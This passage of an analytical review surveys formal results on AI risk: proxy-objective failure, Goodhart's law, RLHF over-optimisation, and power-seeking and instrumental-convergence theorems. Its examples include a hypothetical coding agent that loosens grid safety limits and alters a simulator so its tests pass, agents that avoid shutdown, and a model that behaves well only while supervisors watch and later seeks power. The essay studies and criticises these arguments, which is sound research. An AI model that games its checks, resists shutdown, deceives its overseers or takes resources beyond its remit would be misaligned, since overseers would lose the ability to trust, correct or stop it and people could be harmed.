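That helps a philosopher who doubts that anyone can measure value on a scale, but it makes the result a weaker test of catastrophic risk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem can imply unlimited harm, whereas Neth's conditions support only the conclusions that the outcome is not the best and that it is worse than now. The loss might be slight. On the S-shaped scale, for example, value falls from 0.998 at (3, 3) to 0.986.

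The proof also depends mainly on Actual Balance. If the unmentioned attribute is the number of people alive, its floor is extinction, and hardly anyone would deny that every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Most people would deny the same claim about the elegance of motorway bridges. We can't work out from the mathematics which kind of attribute designers will forget.

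### The long run

All these results describe where the process ends. They don't specify how long it takes, so they apply equally to a robot that needs an afternoon and one that needs a million years. Neth points out that predicting how soon a proxy will fail requires further assumptions about the route the process takes. The theorems also assume that the robot reaches the maximum, which is the four-step argument's assumption of unlimited optimisation power.

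In one of Neth's examples, a university department measures its success by its number of publications. At first this improves its research, but later the department publishes many versions of the same paper. The proxy has failed, though the department's work probably still has some significance, because the department controls little and other people resist. Neth gives two reasons to expect worse from AI. Training often optimises a proxy heavily, and one system may operate across the whole planet.

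Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, called the model a nice formalisation of several important points. But in the same issue Shah rejected the general view that AI risk comes from systems that maximise the wrong utility function, and later wrote that utility maximisation is not a great model of what AI systems will be like by default. Shah thought this was probably a minority view. If Shah is right, the theorems are sound but describe a kind of agent we may never build.

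### Changing the proxy along the way

In the table, true utility rose before it fell, which suggests that people could step in before the decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways of doing so.

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that the proxy omits. From (3, 3), it would then raise happiness to 3.58, leave beauty at 3, and stop with true utility at 6.58. From (2, 2), it would reach (4, 2), where true utility is 6. Every gain in the proxy would then also raise true utility. But somebody would have to make the robot hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

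The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This does not help if the robot may behave as badly as its proxy permits. It could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and the person's only sure protection is to switch it off immediately. So the authors assume an efficient robot, which reduces the omitted attributes only as much as its gains require.

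With an efficient robot, the person can choose proxies by their sensitivity, which is the true utility gained by putting slightly more resources into an attribute. At (4, 2), putting slightly more into beauty adds four times as much utility as putting the same amount into happiness. The person therefore changes the proxy from happiness to beauty, and the robot starts moving back toward the best state at (3.32, 3.32). If nobody intervenes again, it moves past that state and ends near (0, 4.25), which is as bad as the outcome the person was trying to avoid. The paper proves that updating the proxy produces steady improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react.

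Combining the two remedies works even better. If each proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all others constant, it moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. If returns are diminishing, the world converges to the best possible state.

Neth replies that people needed a proxy because they lacked the measurements this solution requires. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so people must be able to measure all of them. To calculate sensitivities, they must also know how true utility responds to each attribute.

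This seems to refute the claim that updating will reach the best state. It is a weaker objection to updating itself, because someone can know that a city now needs clean air more than another factory without being able to write down a complete theory of what makes a city good. Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes helps and suggests a version that requires less knowledge, in which people stop the robot whenever things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This version can still fail, because the damage may appear late, true utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the robot, or the robot may not let people stop it.

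Marklund and colleagues also think this kind of remedy could help. Their catastrophe theorem covers an objective that designers fix before the AI learns about its environment. They expect an AI to do better if it can receive feedback while it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what people want. They leave for future work the question of when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

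*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on updating. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer and so acts as a proxy for their judgement. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated this process four times, each time collecting new preferences about the latest model's answers and training a new reward model. After one round, a model that had moved far from its starting point got negative scores for true quality. After four rounds, models that restarted from the original each time kept positive scores even when they had moved just as far. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

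When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's model instead of restarting, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setup, the robot can always give back what it took. Although developers can restart a small language model, nobody can return the whole world to its earlier state after an AI has changed it.

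However, the experiment doesn't answer Neth's objection. A much larger model stood in for human judges, and the researchers treated its preferences as the truth. They could therefore always measure what they wanted, which Neth says we often can't do.

### What the model adds to the argument

The model gives the most support to the second of the four steps in the argument for extinction, that an agent strongly pursuing an imperfect objective has reason to take resources and change the world. It shows that limited resources and enough optimisation are sufficient for an agent to strip away whatever its objective leaves out, even if it doesn't dislike people or explicitly want resources. But the model assumes that everything people value draws on one budget and that the robot can reallocate all of it. The theorems give no reason to think real agents would be in this position.

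The model assumes the first step by making every proxy incomplete. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* shows that even a proxy that includes every attribute can do harm if it weights them wrongly. The model omits the fourth step, that attempts to restrain the agent fail. In the basic version nobody tries to restrain the robot, and in the interactive version the off switch always works.

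The model includes the third step, that enough disruption kills people, only if we interpret some attribute's floor as death. Its attributes compete for the budget but never depend on one another, so the robot could reduce food to nothing without shrinking the population. Real people need food, air and much else that no designer would think to list. An objective that omits human survival is therefore more dangerous than the model implies, because an agent can kill people by taking any one of these things. But an objective that gives enough weight to survival would be safer than the model implies, because the agent would have to preserve everything that survival requires, including things nobody listed.

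## How accurate must an objective be before strong optimisation is safe?

An objective can cover everything people care about and still contain errors, such as too high a score for one state. Optimisation makes such errors matter more, as explained in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind a common method of training language models. A proxy objective may be accurate on average, but a strong optimiser seeks out the states with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because they are wrong. According to the survey, nobody yet knows in general when optimising a proxy remains safe.

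### One wrong score

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its objective is close enough to true utility, and then deploy it. In their simplest example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
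| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four scores are exactly right, but the crash comes top.

The paper defines an optimiser as a rule that turns starting probabilities for the states into new ones, given an objective and an amount of optimisation power *k*. When *k* is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As *k* grows, the expected score never falls, and the probability of a state scoring within any given distance of the maximum, however small, approaches 1. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(*k* × score) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

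An objective is η-catastrophic if every optimiser, whatever its starting probabilities, eventually brings expected true utility down to η or lower. (Here η is a level of utility, whereas in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* it was the fraction of a loss.) The objective is fully catastrophic if η is the lowest utility of any state.

In the paper's finite framework, the researchers' check limits the share of states that a proxy can score wrongly. If no state has a perfect true utility of 1, some fully catastrophic proxy passes the check once even one wrong score is allowed. Such a proxy matches the true scores except that it gives the worst state a score of 1, as in the railway table.

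A yard with 20 switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. To exclude every catastrophic proxy, the error rate must be below about one in a million, which means every setting must be scored correctly. If one score were wrong, researchers who tested 100,000 settings at random would miss it 91% of the time.

Suppose that half the settings in this larger yard are worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.4, except for one that causes a crash. The crash setting is worth 0 but has a proxy score of 1. The next table shows how a Boltzmann optimiser behaves when it starts with all settings equally likely.

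| Power *k* | Chance of a crash, 2 switches | True utility, 2 switches | Chance of a crash, 20 switches | True utility, 20 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 1 in a million | 0.65 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 1 in 190,000 | 0.90 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 4% | 0.86 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 86% | 0.12 |

At the small junction, optimisation does harm from the start. In the large yard, it helps for a long time before the improvement collapses. The rarity of the bad setting protects less than one might expect. The yard has 262,144 times as many settings as the junction, but the optimiser needs only about 30 times as much power before a crash is more likely than not.

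A limit on the largest error would be enough. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the state the agent chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the chosen state's score can be at most ε too high and the best state's score at most ε too low. At the junction, if errors were at most 0.05, the agent would choose a setting worth at least 0.8, and only the best setting is worth that much. So an objective can be slightly wrong everywhere and still be safe to maximise. But the limit must hold for every state the agent could reach, including those that nobody thought to test.

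The finite result is more lenient if people regard some states as perfect, because a fully catastrophic proxy must then get all of those states wrong as well as the worst one. If a tenth of the settings are perfect, any error rate below a tenth rules out such a proxy. But a proxy that is not fully catastrophic can still be dangerous. If going straight at the junction were worth 1, the single wrong score would make the crash tie with the best setting. The proxy would no longer count as fully catastrophic, because some optimisers would settle on the best setting. However, a Boltzmann optimiser that started with equal probabilities would still end up crashing the trains half the time.

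### From "exists" to "likely"

In the continuous framework, a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which could represent the positions of atoms in a box. The researchers now ignore small errors in the proxy and require only that larger ones be rare. However strictly they define "small" and "rare", some fully catastrophic proxy meets the requirement. To prove this, they take the true utility function and add a spike at the worst state, tall enough to be the maximum and thin enough for tests to miss.

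The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and Cross and colleagues describe their spiked function as not particularly natural. To calculate that likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, so one candidate is a distribution that gives more weight to functions with shorter computer programs. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and the authors point out that a suitable choice of language can make any given function as probable or improbable as we like.

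Even if a proxy has a disastrous maximum, training may never reach it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model step by step toward outputs that score well. If a bad output outscores the best one, training can end at the bad output. An error can also slow training when the best output still scores highest, because the model may stall near a bad output with a middling score on the way to something better.

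### The right list with the wrong weights

In the third framework, which builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy includes every attribute and rises whenever one of them does, but its trade-offs between them can be wrong. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant's AI whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

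The possible end points lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. The theorem is that, if the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, points on the frontier are worth between about 4.25 and 6.64. Optimising any proxy that values both attributes therefore leads to an outcome worth at least about 4.25, whereas the state with neither attribute is worth 0. This rules out a full catastrophe here, and the authors consider the frontier shapes that would allow one "not terribly natural".

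In this world, an objective that lists the right things can weight them quite inaccurately and still do little damage. If beauty gets half its correct weight, the agent ends at about (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47, a loss of only 0.17. Beauty disappears completely only if its weight is less than about a nineteenth of the correct one.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The results so far concern the worst proxy that could pass a check. The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies to every proxy that contains too little information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

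They compare an uninformed policy with an uninformed objective. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings in its neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An uninformed objective has nothing to do with people's preferences, but the agent pursuing it understands the environment very well. In this model, competence is what makes a superintelligent robot with a random objective dangerous, since it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

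Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between the results of these two kinds of ignorance. The authors give the example of a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and gets rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

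The main theorem also depends on attainability, the probability that an agent which knows the environment can bring about a given outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. Let *a* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, *T* the safety threshold, and *b* the average true utility from the best uninformed objective plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true utility is at least *T*, the proxy must carry at least

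(1/*a*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*))]

bits of information about true utility. The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*a* is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of alternatives.

If *a* is one in a million, *T* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is then 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph on a phone. If people supplied the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, since each choice carries at most one bit. That is expensive but feasible. (Supplying this much would not guarantee safety, because the theorem gives only a minimum.)

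Marklund and colleagues nevertheless call the required amount prohibitive and suggest millions or billions of terabytes. The next table shows which inputs produce such figures when the threshold stays at 0.5.

| Attainability *a* | Baseline *b* | Bits in brackets | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2.3 | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 82 | 10 megabytes |
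| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 82 | 10 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |
| 1 in 3.4 quintillion | 0.01 | 2.3 | 1 million terabytes |

For comparison, developers train large language models on roughly ten trillion word fragments, or about 40 terabytes of text at four bytes each. The smallest figure in the table is less than a hundred-millionth of that, and a million terabytes is 25,000 times as much. Much of that text contains little information about human preferences, but the whole could clearly include a few megabytes of it.

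The estimate is based on the assumptions that one outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to write down, and that the list may need millions or billions of outcomes. But the part in brackets reflects how hard it is to find a safe outcome, which can be much easier than writing one out. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about 7 bits are enough to pick a safe one from an agreed list, however long each entry is.

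Safe outcomes might still be as rare as the fourth row requires, because nearly every random terabyte of data is gibberish. A short rule could exclude the gibberish, but the theorem's assumption that values are independent doesn't allow for such a rule.

### Outcomes that differ only in irrelevant details

Marklund and colleagues' second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes. It uses the same formula, except that *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because a group is no more attainable than a single member if similar outcomes are equally attainable in any given environment and each policy leads to one definite outcome.

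That premise fails for details outside the agent's control. Suppose every outcome includes the results of 100 coin tosses that nobody cares about. The agent then has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of attaining any particular outcome, so the first theorem requires an enormous amount of information. If we group the outcomes that differ only in the coins, the agent can reach a group however the coins land, and the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ disappears.

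The formula also uses the single most attainable group. If one group consists of futures in which the AI switches itself off and life goes on as before, a capable agent could almost certainly reach it. Then *a* is close to 1, and with the other inputs from the first row, the minimum drops to about 2.3 bits. The theorem still holds, but it no longer gives any reason to expect a catastrophe.

So the size of the bound depends mostly on how the modeller divides the future. Very fine divisions make independence implausible, while coarse ones can make the bound tiny. To support the claim that safe objectives are out of reach, someone would have to show that some realistic division produces groups that are independent and all hard to attain.

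### Why less capability can be better

A third theorem in the same paper, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from that starting point. The theorem is that, however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually turn out.

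The proof uses a proxy made of random noise plus a small multiple of true utility. On average, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, but the true-utility term favours good ones, so a small amount of optimisation increases true utility.

The large railway yard follows this pattern, with true utility rising from 0.65 to 0.90 before it collapses. But the theorem guarantees a benefit only for some proxy. At the two-switch junction, one state in four has the wrong score, and even the weakest optimisation lowers true utility. The theorem also doesn't show how much optimisation pressure to apply, so it cannot replace methods for limiting an agent, such as stopping rules.

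### Rare, enormous errors

Developers of language models already limit optimisation with a penalty of this kind. They measure how far a model has moved from its original behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities shift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true utility plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty protects against a faulty proxy depends on how common very large errors are.

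A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. For example, the chance that an answer scores above *t* might be 1/*t*³. If a model then gives an answer scoring above a million once in every 100,000 replies, its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the other replies are unchanged, users get almost the same quality as before. If the chance instead shrank exponentially, as e^(−*t*), the same change would have a divergence of about 10, and the penalty would discourage it.

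If errors are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high scores with almost no penalty for diverging from the original model, yet are no more useful than it. Training may not find these models, and the authors think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the best model's true utility grow without limit. Capping the score would prevent the heavy-tailed problem but can create others. For example, an AI trader with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit its largest losses.

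Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score random text and text from a chatbot, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with extreme scores found only modest gains, and the text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. By their theorem, light-tailed errors should be harmless if they are independent of true utility. But other researchers have found that optimising heavily for reward model scores reduces quality, so the errors are probably not independent.

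They also give an example of how dependence between error and true utility can break the result. True utility follows a bell curve around 0. Errors follow a wider bell curve for answers with utility between −1 and 1, and all other answers are scored exactly right. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, and neither utility nor error is heavy-tailed. But nearly all the highest scores belong to answers with utility between −1 and 1, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise expected utility above 1.

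In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises in proportion to the score. If the goal varies less than the error, the expected goal can fall as the score rises. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the formula in the paper implies that each extra unit of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a unit.

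Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. As the score rises, the expected goal falls toward its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. In one example, a tenfold rise in the score divides the expected goal by 100, while with a lighter tail the same rise divides it by 10,000. This reverses the usual advice that lighter tails are safer, because where the errors occur can matter as much as how large they get.

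In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply these results to general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the error or locate the breaking point in advance. This is persuasive, and the large railway yard shows how little warning there might be. They conclude that harm from continued optimisation is a "plausible default". But an unknown tail is not necessarily a bad one, and tests like those of Kwa and colleagues provide at least indirect evidence about it. Maier and colleagues also stress that training never produces a perfect maximiser of its objective. That is another source of error, but it also makes theorems about perfect maximisers less directly relevant.

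### Seven meanings of catastrophe

All these authors write about catastrophe or severe failure, but they mean very different things.

| Work | What counts as the bad outcome | How far it is from human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Kovarik and colleagues | Everyone is dead | It is extinction |
| *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* | A chosen fraction of what people have achieved, compared with an arbitrary world, is lost | Close if the fraction is 1, possibly far if it is small |
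| Cross and colleagues | Expected true utility ends at or below η, or at the lowest possible value | Anything from bad restaurant food to extinction or worse |
| Marklund and colleagues, on consequentialist objectives | Expected true utility is below a chosen safety threshold | Could be a blackout; extinction needs a further argument |
| Kwa and colleagues | The trained model is no more useful than the original | Very far |
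| Majka and El-Mhamdi | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Depends entirely on what the minimum stands for |
| Maier and colleagues | People irreversibly lose control of AI | Close, but people might survive |

The catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe is a wasted training run. Their theorem is good evidence that a KL penalty is an unreliable safeguard, but it doesn't directly support any claim about human survival. What Cross and colleagues call full catastrophe can be as bad as the worst state in the model, and their proofs hold whether that state is a collision at a junction or human extinction.

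## Would agents with most goals take resources and disrupt their surroundings?

The second step of the argument for extinction is that an agent has reason to take resources and change the world. This step rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same instrumental ones, so it doesn't depend on any particular mistake in the agent's objective. Researchers have mostly tried to prove instrumental convergence by putting resources into a model and working out when an agent takes them, or by counting the goals that favour one action over another.

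### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. Each region has a state, and at every step the agent chooses an action in each region. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and an action can use up, return or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

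Suppose the agent can do something in such a region that returns all the resources it uses and yields extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. Suppose also that the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere. The theorem is that every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. Any strategy that takes nothing achieves less elsewhere, and the agent gains nothing by sparing the region because it doesn't care what happens there.

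Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. The agent still takes the resources if they add more value elsewhere than it could lose from any change in the region. So it leaves the region alone only if it would use up more resources than it gained, has no use for the resources, or cares enough about the state of the region.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which the agent can use to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 0000, and people live in a neighboring region that reads 1010. Using only its own bits, the agent can burn two and change the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it can change all of its own and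 score 4. It would leave their region alone if keeping the pattern 1010 were worth more than 2 to it. Caring about the region in some other way wouldn't protect the pattern. For example, an agent that wants 1s there too would destroy it by converting or burning nearly every 0.

This is a good answer to people who expect a powerful AI to ignore us because space contains far more energy than the Earth. An agent that can harvest both does better by harvesting both, and sunlight alone delivers about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that sceptics must show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. That is hard to show in their model because the agent acts everywhere at once and loses nothing by taking time. A real agent might do better to start on the asteroids than to spend ten years dismantling cities. The model also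 has nobody who fights back, so a game-theoretic model is needed to test whether seizing resources benefits an agent that faces an opponent.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do without explicit resources. They take a Markov decision problem, fix its states and the moves between them, and vary the rewards. The power of a state *s* measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

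Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*(*s*) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get starting from *s*, and γ is the discount rate. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total over endless steps into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can go left to an end state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction that leads to three other end states, B, C and D. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

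If the agent wants the highest reward in the long run, only the end state matters, so it goes left only if A has the highest reward of the four. In any reward function where A has the highest reward, we can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D.

| Reward function | A | B | C | D | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Left |
| A and B swapped | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Right |
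| A and C swapped | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| A and D swapped | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Right |

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the end states, of which 6 lead left and 18 lead right. Each reward function that favours left can therefore be matched with three that favour right. Turner and colleagues prove which side has the larger count in cases like this, and a later theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the three-to-one ratio.

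If A stands for being switched off, staying on is better under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while avoiding it leaves thousands of other states within reach. Under most reward functions over the game's states, it is therefore better to keep Pac-Man alive for now, even though few of these functions resemble the game's actual scoring.

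However, an action that leads to more power is not always optimal for more goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal for twice as many reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli extend these results from perfect optimisers to any retargetable decision procedure, which roughly means one that can be redirected from one outcome to others by changing its settings. Many learning algorithms are retargetable within the limits of their competence, though a procedure that always picks the same action is not. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, whichever items researchers reward, so they can't redirect it to a goal elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that searches much more widely, probably can be redirected.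 Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want systems that they can redirect to many tasks. If so, the flexibility that makes an AI useful would also make it tend to keep its options open.

### Which goals would training produce?

A count of goals gives a probability only if the goals counted are equally likely. Thorstad regards this as a basic flaw in the theorems, and gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of rearranging the person's values among the options would favour a crime. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Similarly, if developers train an agent to prefer A and the training works, it goes left, and the 18 reward functions that lead right are irrelevant.

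Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats random goals as a way to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, and doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be close to random.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar try to extend the theorem to trained agents. They consider an agent that has finished training and faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid shutdown. Training narrows down its possible goals, but many reward functions still fit the training data. If one of these favours shutdown, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can stay in or keep returning to, without changing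 any reward received in training. Under the new reward function, an agent that cares enough about the future avoids shutdown, because it can repeatedly collect the reward originally assigned to shutdown.

This improves the count by limiting it to goals that the agent might plausibly have learned. In the tree above, suppose training covered only B and gave it a low reward. The rewards of A, C and D can still be swapped, so two thirds of the remaining goals lead right. If training also covered A and gave it the highest possible reward, none of the remaining goals would lead right. The argument therefore depends on the training data leaving out shutdown, which developers could include. It also counts all goals that fit the data equally, although a learning algorithm may be much more likely to produce some of them than others.

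An agent can do well in training and still learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But the goal it learned was closely related to the right one, not a random rearrangement of it. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reply based on how training could strengthen a misaligned goal. Suppose an AI develops such a goal and understands that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well while they are watching, and the high rewards it earns strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. After deployment it seeks power more openly. If this is right, training could favour power-seeking goals even if they were rare at first. This argument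 is more promising than counting goals, but it is a prose argument about how learning works, and the power-seeking theorems don't support it.

### Are more options dangerous to anyone else?

Power in these theorems is the ability to achieve many goals, and an agent can want it for harmless reasons. Thorstad notes that an agent that wanted to save the whales would also try to put itself in a good position to do so. Avoiding shutdown would help a hostile agent succeed, but it isn't a plan for taking over and doesn't explain why the agent was hostile. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they admit that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone.

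Tarsney uses an example about pizza to show that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are all so meek that they accept any topping anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the order. They lose this power when they want different toppings and won't give way. An AI whose goals conflict with ours would be like the friends who won't give way, but the conflict comes from the goals, which the theorems don't specify.

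Thorstad's most awkward case for the theorems, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If A becomes ten such states in the tree above, 10 of the 13 end states are on the left, and about 77% of random goals now lead there. Either the danger is easy to remove or, more plausibly, a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. But if agents treat similar states alike, we can predict little about what they will do from the number of states.

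The same problem affects what the theorems imply about damage. Turner and colleagues point out that an optimal agent in a room with a vase tends not to break it immediately, because it would then lose the option of having an intact vase. But suppose the model has one state for the intact vase and 1,000 for different arrangements of the pieces. If the agent's goal ranks these end states at random, a broken vase ranks first 1,000 times out of 1,001, so the agent nearly always breaks it eventually. If the modeller treats all the broken arrangements as one state, the proportion falls to a half.

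### How strong is the pull?

Even a real bias toward taking resources might be too weak to matter. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. How much it wants one possible world is independent of how much it wants any other. In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is compatible with the three-to-one ratio in the tree because the agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, but it goes left only if it prefers A to all of B, C and D.

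Gallow finds that when there are more choices or more steps, the agent is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward acts that give it more choices later. These biases can be small. In one example with three acts, the agent picks the most predictable act 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time. The biases can also conflict, because an act that opens up more choices may make the future less predictable. In an online discussion of one such case, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

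Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, which seems to contradict the result about regions. The disagreement is mostly about whether agents care how they get what they want. Gallow allows an agent that loves calculating the digits of π to dislike interrupting its calculations to turn people into computers. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent indifferent to people's region has no such reluctance, so extra resources can only help it. Gallow is right that real agents could have preferences about means, but Gallow's assumption that desires for different worlds are unrelated is hard to accept. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds about equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, which is why resources are useful to it.

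Tarsney takes a middle view. An agent's position in the world determines which lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can choose. Tarsney compares four definitions of when one position is more powerful than another, and asks whether an agent with random goals would choose the more powerful one.

| The more powerful position offers | Does an agent with random goals choose it? |
|---|---|
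| Every lottery the other does, and more | More often than not |
| Room to improve on the other's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly |
| Every lottery the other does and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Room to improve in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | More often than not |

Money and energy come close to meeting the second definition, because they raise the chance of success at almost anything. The first two definitions also avoid the problem with Dreamland, because they compare the same outcomes in both positions, and counting sheep doesn't give an agent access to anything outside Dreamland. But they rank very few real choices, because most actions close off some outcomes.

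Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one of them to a half, with the rest equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others chooses the first position because it can then be certain of avoiding the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome chooses the second because its chance of getting that outcome is one half instead of one third. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

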